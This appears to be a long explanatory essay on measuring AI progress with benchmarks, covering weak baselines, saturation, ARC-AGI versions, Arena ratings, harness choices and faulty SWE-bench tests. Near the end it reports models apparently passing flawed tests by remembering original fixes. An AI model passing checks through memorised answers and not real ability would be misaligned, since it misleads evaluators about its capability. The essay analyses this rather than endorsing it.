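When two rivals are compared on the same date, e cancels out but the difference in f remains. Two releases in the same family share the same f, so comparing them leaves the change in e instead. If the test and its conditions stay the same, the scores accurately measure how much each company has improved, even though they may rank the two companies wrongly.

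An engineer interviewed for *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the same point about body weight. He called it "a great measurement week to week", but said that one person's weight isn't comparable with another's because their health and build differ. Willison now uses his pelicans in much the same way.

The possible errors affect each use differently:

| Error in the scores | Comparing rivals on one date | Following one family over time | Judging whether a model is good enough |
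|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every model and date | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Same for every model, but changes between dates | Right | Wrong | Wrong on at least one date |
| Fixed within a family, but differs between families | May be wrong | Right | Wrong for at least one family |
| Changes from release to release | May be wrong | May be wrong | May be wrong |

The third row depends on a company continuing to train its models in the same way. If it starts training on multiple-choice questions one year, its next model will seem to have improved more than it has.

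### Do published gains add up?

Gains from same-date comparisons can be added up to record progress only if each comparison starts from the system that won the last one. In the example with four models, the gains from A to B and from C to D add up to 6 points, but the true progress is 9 because nobody measured the step from B to C. In research on text retrieval, adding up the gains would have given a total far too high.

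Text retrieval means finding the documents that best answer a query. Researchers often test retrieval systems on collections from TREC, a long-running evaluation programme that supplies documents, queries and judgements of which documents are relevant. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathers the results published on TREC collections at two major conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. The results came from 108 papers, according to a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*.

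A typical paper added a new technique to an existing system, called the baseline, and reported a gain that was often statistically significant. But the baselines were generally weak, and many scored below the median of the systems that teams had originally entered in TREC. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic entry from that original group. Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence that retrieval had improved in ten years. On one collection, a free search system called Terrier scored 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1, better than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

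Every team can report a real gain while the field makes no progress. In a made-up example, three teams each start from a baseline score of 0.20 and reach 0.22, 0.23 and 0.22. Their gains add up to 0.07, but the best of the three systems is only 0.03 above the baseline, and a system that scored 0.25 may already have existed.

The gains from all three techniques may not add up when combined, because two techniques can solve the same problem. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) applied six techniques that make search results more varied to 71 sets of results from TREC, ranging from weak to strong. A significant gain over a weak baseline did not reliably predict a gain over a strong one, and sometimes a technique made a strong baseline worse.

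Kharazmi and colleagues also thought that other researchers had read too much into the 2009 findings. The graphs compared systems given only a short query with TREC's best scores, which usually came from systems given a much longer description of what to find. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only systems given short queries, some published systems beat the best TREC score, and on two collections most of them did. The original survey had also shown steady improvement on one TREC task, finding the key web pages about a topic. So the claim that retrieval had not improved at all was too strong, though many of the baselines were weak.

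Baselines were often still weak ten years later. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined 109 papers with results on a single TREC collection from 2004. In 36 papers the baseline was below the original TREC median, and only six papers reported a score above TREC's best. The highest score dated from 2009. Yang and colleagues also added five neural network models to a well-tuned older method that, on its own, beat 86 of the 109 papers. Only one of the five produced a significant improvement, from 0.303 to 0.315.

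All 109 papers in the second survey used the same collection, so anyone could have put the scores in order of date and seen that they weren't rising, but most researchers compared only their own scores before and after a change. Armstrong and colleagues had proposed regular comparisons over time and had built an online database of results to support them. Lin (2018) contrasted retrieval with computational linguistics, where each paper tends to repeat the earlier results and add its own, so that a leaderboard passes from one paper to the next.

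The same problem can arise when AI companies announce new models. Ten announcements that each report a gain over some competitor don't form a record of progress unless each model after the first is compared with the one announced just before it.

### Direction and level

Koyejo makes a different distinction, between a benchmark as a compass and as a certificate. A compass shows whether one model is better than another, while a certificate shows whether a model is good enough to trust with a job. Koyejo relates this to an older distinction in the evaluation of social and educational programmes. Formative evaluation helps people improve something while they are developing it, and summative evaluation tests whether the finished product works. A mistake in formative evaluation usually wastes some of the developers' work, but a mistake in summative evaluation can harm users who had no say in the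 test.

Same-date comparisons and progress records may each need either a compass, which shows direction, or a certificate, which shows level. A buyer who has already decided to use AI only needs to know which model is best, but one who is still deciding whether to use AI at all also needs to know whether the best model is good enough. Likewise, a developer who tests a new version every month can follow its progress with a judge that is always 4 points too strict. A hospital that wants to know when AI first matched its doctors can't rely on that judge, because if the best models improve by 6 points a year, as they do in the example, an error of 4 points moves the date by eight months.

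Wang and Heckel give a real example from medicine. They tested models on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark that requires models to diagnose patients from their history, examinations and test results. Base models did poorly when tested directly, but after practising on the task, their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. The year in which AI caught up with doctors would therefore depend on whether the models practised before the test.

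People who use benchmarks at work also differ in whether they need to know which model is better or how good a model is. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All three groups used benchmarks to judge whether one model was better than another. This was often enough for the researchers, one of whom said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. The product and policy workers usually wanted to know whether a model was good enough, and often found that they couldn't learn this from benchmarks. One policy researcher said that informing policy requires understanding "the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities".

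Low scores mattered more to the interviewees than high ones. One said a falling score had led a product team to find a mistake and undo a change, and another called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. High scores rarely settled a decision, and a software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. The interviews show that a team can rely on a benchmark every week to see whether its model is improving and still not trust it as a test of whether the model is ready. They can't show how common these views are, because there were only 19 interviewees, some of whom the researchers found through other participants.

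One of the policy researchers preferred to have people try a model and form an impression, because this method still works when a new type of model makes many benchmarks obsolete. That is an advantage for a record meant to last for years. But people who have seen many good models may become harder to impress, and they would then judge models more strictly in the second year than in the first.

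## Choosing tasks: separating close rivals or lasting for years

Benchmark designers have to decide how hard to make their tasks. Tasks that separate today's best models may be too easy next year, but harder tasks that would stay useful for longer may be too hard for every model today. A simple curve can quantify this trade-off.

### How capability turns into a score

The curve in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams:

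score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The score, from 0 to 1, is what a model should get on average. C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both in points on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how quickly the score rises with capability, and exp is the exponential function. When C equals D, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. A more capable model should score above 50% and a less capable one below it. The curve is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

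Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from many models' scores on many benchmarks, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its documentation compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI (presumably the first version) has a slope of 0.21. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level and GPT-5's, a model's score should therefore rise from about 23% to 59% on WeirdML and from about 4% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

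Rearranging the formula gives the capability a model needs for any score:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

The logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39, for a score of 80% and −1.39 for a score of 20%. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 2.77/a points of capability, or about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

### What a steep test gains and loses

Suppose that two models are 3 points apart in capability. The gap between their scores depends on the slope of the test and on how close the models are to its difficulty:

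| Capability of the two models | Gap on WeirdML | Gap on ARC-AGI |
|---|---:|---:|
| 125 and 128 | 3.6 percentage points | 1.2 |
| 135 and 138 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 145 and 148 | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| 155 and 158 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 165 and 168 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

Both tests separate models best near their difficulty. ARC-AGI is much better there, but by 165 it hardly separates the two models at all.

Whether a gap is large enough to be useful depends on the noise, meaning how much scores vary by chance. For each extra point of capability, the score rises by a × score × (1 − score). At 50%, this is a/4, or 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5.25 on ARC-AGI. If the noise is 3 percentage points on both, an evaluator can place a model to within about 1.5 points of capability using WeirdML and 0.6 using ARC-AGI. Statisticians define a test's information as one divided by the square of this uncertainty:

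information = (a × score × (1 − score) / noise)²

If the noise is equal, information at the centre therefore grows with the square of the slope. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is about seven times as informative there ((0.21/0.08)² ≈ 6.9). An evaluator would have to average about seven tests like WeirdML, with independent errors, to get the same precision.

Some benchmarks are noisier than others, and Epoch AI estimates the noise separately for each one. If ARC-AGI's scores were 2.6 times as noisy as WeirdML's, ARC-AGI would lose its advantage. Epoch AI also assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. Under that assumption, a benchmark gives about 36% as much information about a model that scores 90% as about one that scores 50%, and about 4% as much about a model that scores 99%. With constant noise, the figure at 90% would be 13%. Epoch AI places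 a model on its scale only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The best models have gained about 14 points a year on this scale since September 2024. At that pace they would go from 20% to 80% in about 2.5 years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is the better choice for comparing rivals near 145. WeirdML would record progress for more than twice as long, but two releases a few points apart may look the same on it.

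### Which tasks to write

A test's slope depends partly on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. In a made-up example, Anna and Ben each write 300 tasks, all with a slope of 0.3. Anna gives all her tasks a difficulty of 150, the current level of the best models. Ben spreads his evenly from 120 to 180. Two models at 148.5 and 151.5 should score 22 percentage points apart on Anna's test and 5 on Ben's. About a year later, two new models at 165 and 168 are less than 1 point apart on Anna's test but still 5 apart on Ben's.

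Ben's test is a little stronger than it looks from the 5-point gap, because most of his tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible for any given model, so luck affects the total less. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 points on his test and 2.9 on Anna's. Even so, he has to run all of his tasks, and most of them contribute little to any one comparison.

A set of steep tests at different difficulties can do the same job as Ben's test. Epoch AI notes that a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates in its Capabilities Index more precise.

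Writing hard tasks may also become more expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark's value as the sum of what its tasks contribute. A task contributes most when its difficulty matches the capability of the best models, and less if it has leaked or companies have trained for it. As models improve, easy tasks stop contributing and someone has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that few experts can do this, so the cost rises faster and faster. They also expect private benchmark makers to spend too little, because they receive only part of the benefit to society.

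The accelerating cost is an assumption of their model. It is plausible for exam questions in advanced science, but less so for tasks that are hard only for AI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are, in ARC Prize's words, "easy (and even fun) for humans", so their makers didn't need to be at the limit of human ability in any field. They did need to find something that models were bad at, and finding such things may also get harder.

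Benchmark designers must separately decide how much room to leave above the best model's score. A test is most informative when the best model scores 50%, but half of its scale is then already used up. If the best model scores 1%, there is plenty of room for progress, but the test can't yet show which of today's models is better. A buyer would learn almost nothing from such a test, but it can still begin a record of progress, because scores near zero show what models could not do at the time.

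Tasks also differ in how long they stay meaningful. SvelteBench is useful to someone who writes Svelte code today, but its scores would mean little if developers moved to another framework. Drawing a pelican on a bicycle will be the same task in ten years, as will solving a puzzle that requires no outside knowledge. But hardly anyone needs these tasks done, so a model can get much better at them without becoming more useful. METR, a research organisation, partly avoids this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people, a unit that should keep its meaning even when the tasks change.

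### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied which kinds of benchmark last. They read 61 documents that major developers had published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five documents and had clear rules and recent results. They then added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests, for a total of 60.

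They gave each benchmark a saturation index based on its best and fifth-best scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

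The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the study calculated the error. To keep very large tests from dominating, it used the square root of the number of questions, so Math-500 counted as having only about 22. With all 500, the error would be about 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which is low. When the study recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks using the full number of questions, only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

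The index also doesn't account for how close the top scores are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, had an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%.

Older benchmarks were saturated only somewhat more often than newer ones. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age and the number of questions were still the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. However, the effect of the number of questions partly follows from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller error and so gets a lower index for the same gap between models. The smaller error is also a real advantage, since it lets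 larger tests detect smaller differences.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the experts. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice had no clear effect on saturation. Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger, replacing tasks regularly and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

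ARC-AGI was cited as one example of an expert-written benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years, but by late 2026 its first two versions no longer fit that description well.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 as a set of visual puzzles. Version 2, with harder puzzles, followed in March 2025, and version 3, with interactive games, in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release version 4 in the first quarter of 2027. Version 1 was the newest version for more than five years, and version 2 for one year. Version 3 may also be the newest for only about a year.

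ARC Prize's results show how the versions overlap. Its column for version 3 gives each model's best result, whichever harness it used:

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
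| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5 reached 98.5% on version 1 on 9 June. In the nearly six months since, nine entries have matched that score and none has beaten it. Over the same period, the best score on version 2 rose from Fable 5's 89.2% to 95.8%. When version 3 came out in March, The Decoder described both older versions as effectively saturated. That was slightly early for version 2, though scores on it now have little room to rise.

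Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being compared, and the older versions are still useful for comparing weaker ones. On version 1, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7%, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5%. Version 3 would probably be little help in choosing among such models, since even the stronger Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55% on it.

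Each new version also changed what the test measures. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tie on version 1 and are 2.2 points apart on version 2, but Sonnet leads by about 70 points on version 3. GPT-5.6 is ahead of Claude Opus 5 on version 2 and far behind it on version 3. The harness may explain part of these differences. But the games also require exploring, remembering and planning over many moves, and a model can be good at static puzzles without having these skills. The curve uses one number, C, to describe a model's capability, so it can't represent two models whose order changes from one version to the next.

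Scores on version 3 also rose much faster than the curve would suggest. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score at launch was 0.51%. By 3 September, ARC Prize had recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness. At 14 points a year, capability would have risen by about 6 points in that time, enough to raise the score to only about 2% on a test with ARC-AGI-1's slope. Version 3 may have a much steeper slope, companies may have improved faster at this kind of task than at others, or general capability may have risen unusually fast. A designer who had used the earlier trend to decide how much room to leave for improvement would have left far too little.

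Version 3 is still unsaturated in some set-ups. With the standard harness, Faisal reports scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, so the three models are easy to tell apart.

Entrants in ARC Prize's public contest, whose programs must run offline, have improved later than the leading commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry on version 2 scored 24% in 2025, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. Faisal reports that the winner scored 91.25% in 2026 and that four teams passed 85%.

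So ARC Prize has kept its test useful for comparing leading models by repeatedly replacing it, which leaves three short records instead of one long one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes the same difficulty across benchmarks. He measures how well a benchmark separates models by the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period. For the five leading releases between 13 October and 17 November, the standard deviation is zero on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.7 points on ARC-AGI-2. The set of useful tests keeps changing as old benchmarks stop separating models and new ones arrive. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks but could fill only 42% of the table, because people had stopped running the early benchmarks before the later models appeared, and the later benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out.

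ARC Prize reduces this problem by still testing most new models on versions 1 and 2. Keeping version 1 costs more, but without it nobody could compare a new small model with the small models of earlier years.

### Hidden and published tasks

A benchmark maker also has to decide who may see the tasks. ARC Prize publishes some tasks and scores models on others that it keeps hidden. It calls the hidden tasks for commercial models semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers during a test. It says the hidden games in version 3 prevent models from succeeding by memorisation.

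Published tasks let readers examine the individual problems behind a score. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks at max effort, 56.0% at high and 46.0% at low. The page also lists whether it passed or failed each of 120 public tasks at each level. At max effort the model failed some puzzles that it solved at high effort, which the totals don't show. Readers can also open any public puzzle and judge whether it is reasonable to ask.

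Switching between semi-private and public tasks would distort a record of progress, as switching to ImageNet's second test set would have done. Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on version 3's semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones. The public games may be easier, or the company may have used them in training, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Tasks for a same-date comparison need to stay secret only until the test is over. An evaluator can write new tasks, test every model on them and publish them the same day. A progress record has to reuse at least some of its tasks for years. Each test is another chance for them to leak, and while they stay secret, readers have to trust the evaluator's description of them. Willison's pelican test uses a public prompt, and anyone can look at the pictures, but readers have to wonder whether companies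 have prepared their models for it.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of 60 are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if no private benchmarks had been saturated, a simple comparison of counts would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

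A larger sample might well give the same result, because even a private test will saturate once models can really do its tasks. Secrecy prevents contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues' index can't detect contamination because it measures only how close together the leading models are. Their finding is a reason not to expect a hidden test to last longer, but it doesn't justify publishing the tasks before comparing rivals.

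Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping the tasks secret but publishing the procedures for choosing and grading them. They argue that both measures make a benchmark more valid. They would have an independent body maintain a protected pool of tasks and keep adding new ones. For a record of progress, the evaluator could also publish each task after retiring it. Readers could then check the old results, although nobody could safely use those tasks to test a new model.

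## Scoring rules and test conditions

A benchmark's maintainers can keep the same tasks for years but change how they grade answers or what models can use to produce them. Either kind of change can affect scores, and some changes are easier to correct afterwards than others.

### Three kinds of scoring

Some tasks have an exact answer that software can check. For example, on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a program looks for a line such as "Answer: B". The program applies the same rule to every model tested on one date, and anyone who keeps it can apply that rule ten years later. But the score may depend on formatting as well as knowledge of science. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so an early model called Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, although random guessing would give 25%. A later model that knew no more science but followed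 the format would seem to have made progress.

Other tasks need a judge with written criteria, such as whether a report covers the main risks, but the judge's scores may vary. Ehrenberg (2026) announced in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that a panel of models would now grade outputs on that coding benchmark, to reduce the variance. If three judges make independent errors of the same size, their average has about 58% of one judge's error. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three share, such as scoring long answers too highly. A panel therefore makes comparisons between models on the same date more precise, but its scores can't continue a series that began with a different judge unless the panel also grades the earlier outputs.

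The same update gave each model three attempts at each task and two scores. Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^3 only if all three do. Suppose that model A has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others. Both average 60%, but A scores 93.6% on pass@3 and 21.6% on pass^3, while B scores 60% on both. Someone who can check the results and pick the best of three would prefer A, and someone who needs the same result every time would prefer B. A progress record can use either score, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

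In preference scoring, a person or a model picks the better of two outputs. Nobody has to define a good answer, and there is no maximum score, so the method suits both comparing models and tracking progress over several years. However, it doesn't show how good either output is, since one wins even when both are bad.

### Elo ratings on Arena

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects preferences on a large scale. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. A simple percentage of wins would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents, so Arena converts the votes into Elo-type ratings, as Willison did with his contests between pelicans. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the wins against B is:

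share = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In a list of the best text models at each price, from the second half of 2026, Arena gives Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 a rating of 1500 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash 1475. With a lead of 25 points, Muse Spark's expected share is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.866) ≈ 0.536

Muse Spark should win about 53.6% of its votes against GLM, leaving out ties. That share would differ significantly from an even split only after about 750 votes. Muse Spark costs $3.50 per million tokens and GLM costs $0.21, so a buyer might well decide that the lead isn't worth 17 times the price. Even when the lead is large, the weaker model still wins many votes. Claude Fable 5 tops the list with 1506, 200 points above IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, but Granite should still win about 24% of the time.

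The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any expected share. A rating of 1500 has no meaning by itself, and a model rated 1500 is not twice as good as one rated 750. Keeping the scale steady over the years requires an anchor, such as one model whose rating never changes.

An anchor fixes the position of the scale, but the gaps between models also depend on who votes and which prompts they vote on. Almost every model can answer an easy question, so votes on easy questions are close to even. Hard questions widen the gaps. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a separate ranking from November 2025 that uses only the most expert 5.5% of prompts and shows wider gaps between models. If Arena's users begin to ask harder questions, the gap between two models on the main board can grow even if neither model has changed.

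Arena has changed which votes it counts several times. In September 2025 it began to remove votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a video prompt can vote on the results. Previously, other members of a Discord community could vote too. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. These chats had longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to, so it added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases. These changes probably improved the current ranking, but each one changed what a rating measures.

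The choice of rivals can also affect a model's rating. The formula assumes one number per model is enough to predict every contest, but people's preferences may go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A's rating then rises if Arena adds more models like B and falls if it adds more like C.

Comparing ratings from different years is risky. In April 2025, a table reproduced by Willison had Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place with a rating of 1439. Fable 5's rating of 1506 is 67 points higher, which the formula converts to an expected share of about 60% for Fable 5. But the two ratings come from different votes, prompts and rivals, so the real share could be quite different. Taking both ratings from one current table is better, and collecting new votes between the two models is better still, if the older one is still available.

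### Private variants and unpublished scores

Ratings also depend on which results companies publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used data on two million Arena votes and audited 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let a few companies, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many variants of a model in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

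Picking the best of 27 scores raises the published rating partly because some variants are better and partly through luck. The April 2025 table allows a rough estimate of the luck. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a new model with 3,325 votes, had a 95% confidence interval 23 points wide, so its standard error was about 6 points. If 27 equally good variants had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average. In the same table, the second and fifth models were only 15 points apart.

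New votes on the released model should remove the luck, as long as it is the same model that was tested. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that did so well on Arena, which Arena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Mark Zuckerberg later said that tuning a version for the top of the board had been relatively easy for his team. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it has marked the score as preliminary until the public version has enough votes of its own.

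Companies also receive different amounts of data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on Arena data is another way of practising for the test, and it favours companies with many popular models on the site.

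Missing results are at least as serious a problem for a progress record as for a comparison of models. If companies test more variants each year and publish only the best, the ratings will rise faster than the typical model improves. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired. A model removed in 2024 has votes only on that year's prompts and against that year's rivals, so its rating becomes less comparable with those of new models.

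Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time, and list every model it removes. Several of them worked for Cohere and had entered its models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and it doesn't invalidate their finding about the 27 variants.

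### The same harness for every model, or the best one for each

An evaluator can compare models fairly by giving them all the same harness or by giving each the harness that suits it best. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a test in which every model uses a simple command-line harness called Terminus-2. The result shows what the models can do with the same harness. A programmer who will use each model in its developer's software may learn more from a test with that software.

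A progress record needs the same harness for years, but an old harness can become unfair to new models. Developers train new models to use new tools and work for longer, and an old harness may not allow either. Epoch AI faced this conflict with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation made major changes to its harness, software environments and token limits on 12 February 2026. When it retested key models, the same models scored significantly higher.

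Epoch AI numbered the new test version 2.0.0 and left the earlier results out of its default graph, because combining them with the new ones would have shown gains from the harness as progress. The graph now includes only models that Epoch AI tested after the change, so some of the history is missing. The new harness includes a text editor in Anthropic's style and a tool for applying changes in OpenAI's style, so that it suits more than one company's models. Epoch AI chose tools that had lasted through several generations of models, which should also delay the next upgrade.

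Test conditions can affect scores even in a format as simple as multiple choice. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes that different settings cause such gaps, but it often can't tell which settings are responsible because evaluators don't publish their prompts or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

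ARC-AGI-3 has the clearest example, because ARC Prize ran the same model with two harnesses at every level of reasoning effort. The Decoder explained in July why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly in the official harness: it discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize published these results for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and with the one adapted to OpenAI's software, which keeps the reasoning:

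| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The score depends heavily on effort with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapted one. The difference between the harnesses is 80 points at low effort and 36 at max, so an evaluator who tested at only one level would get an estimate of the harness's effect that depends on the level chosen. Max effort also cost the least with either harness. A model that thinks more per move probably needs fewer moves, so higher effort can save money on a long task.

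*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. This was 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, but only 0.1 points higher with the adapted one, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%. Scores with the standard harness understate what a customer can get from the model, but only they can still record much progress.

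The choice of harness can also change which company is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in Faisal's scores with the standard harness, but trails it by about 2 in ARC Prize's table of best results. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with labels. It treats the standard harness as the test of how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the adapted harness as the test of what a model can do with features its maker designed for it.

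A record of progress could follow the best score at any cost, the best score within a fixed budget or the score at a fixed effort setting, and the three could show different rates of progress. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported tests of o3 with 6 samples and with 1,024, and the larger test took 172 times as much computing power. With a limit of $20,000 per test, GPT-6 Astra would have no score in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapted one. ARC Prize's leaderboard connects a model's results at different effort levels with a line, and Ehrenberg now plots similar curves for top models. These curves let readers compare models at equal cost without assuming that "high" effort means the same thing for each.

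### Tests that reject correct answers

A grader can be wrong even when it is a program. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report or request that developers have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Two sets of tests that the model can't see then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

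OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained that many of SWE-bench's original tests were so specific that they could reject correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that serious faults remained in about 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks.

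In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a program read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a solution that called the function something else failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't specified. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

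If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives Claude Opus 5 97% as of 1 September 2026. A model with that score on the original 500 tasks would have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some models may have guessed what the tests required, but they may also have remembered it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted.

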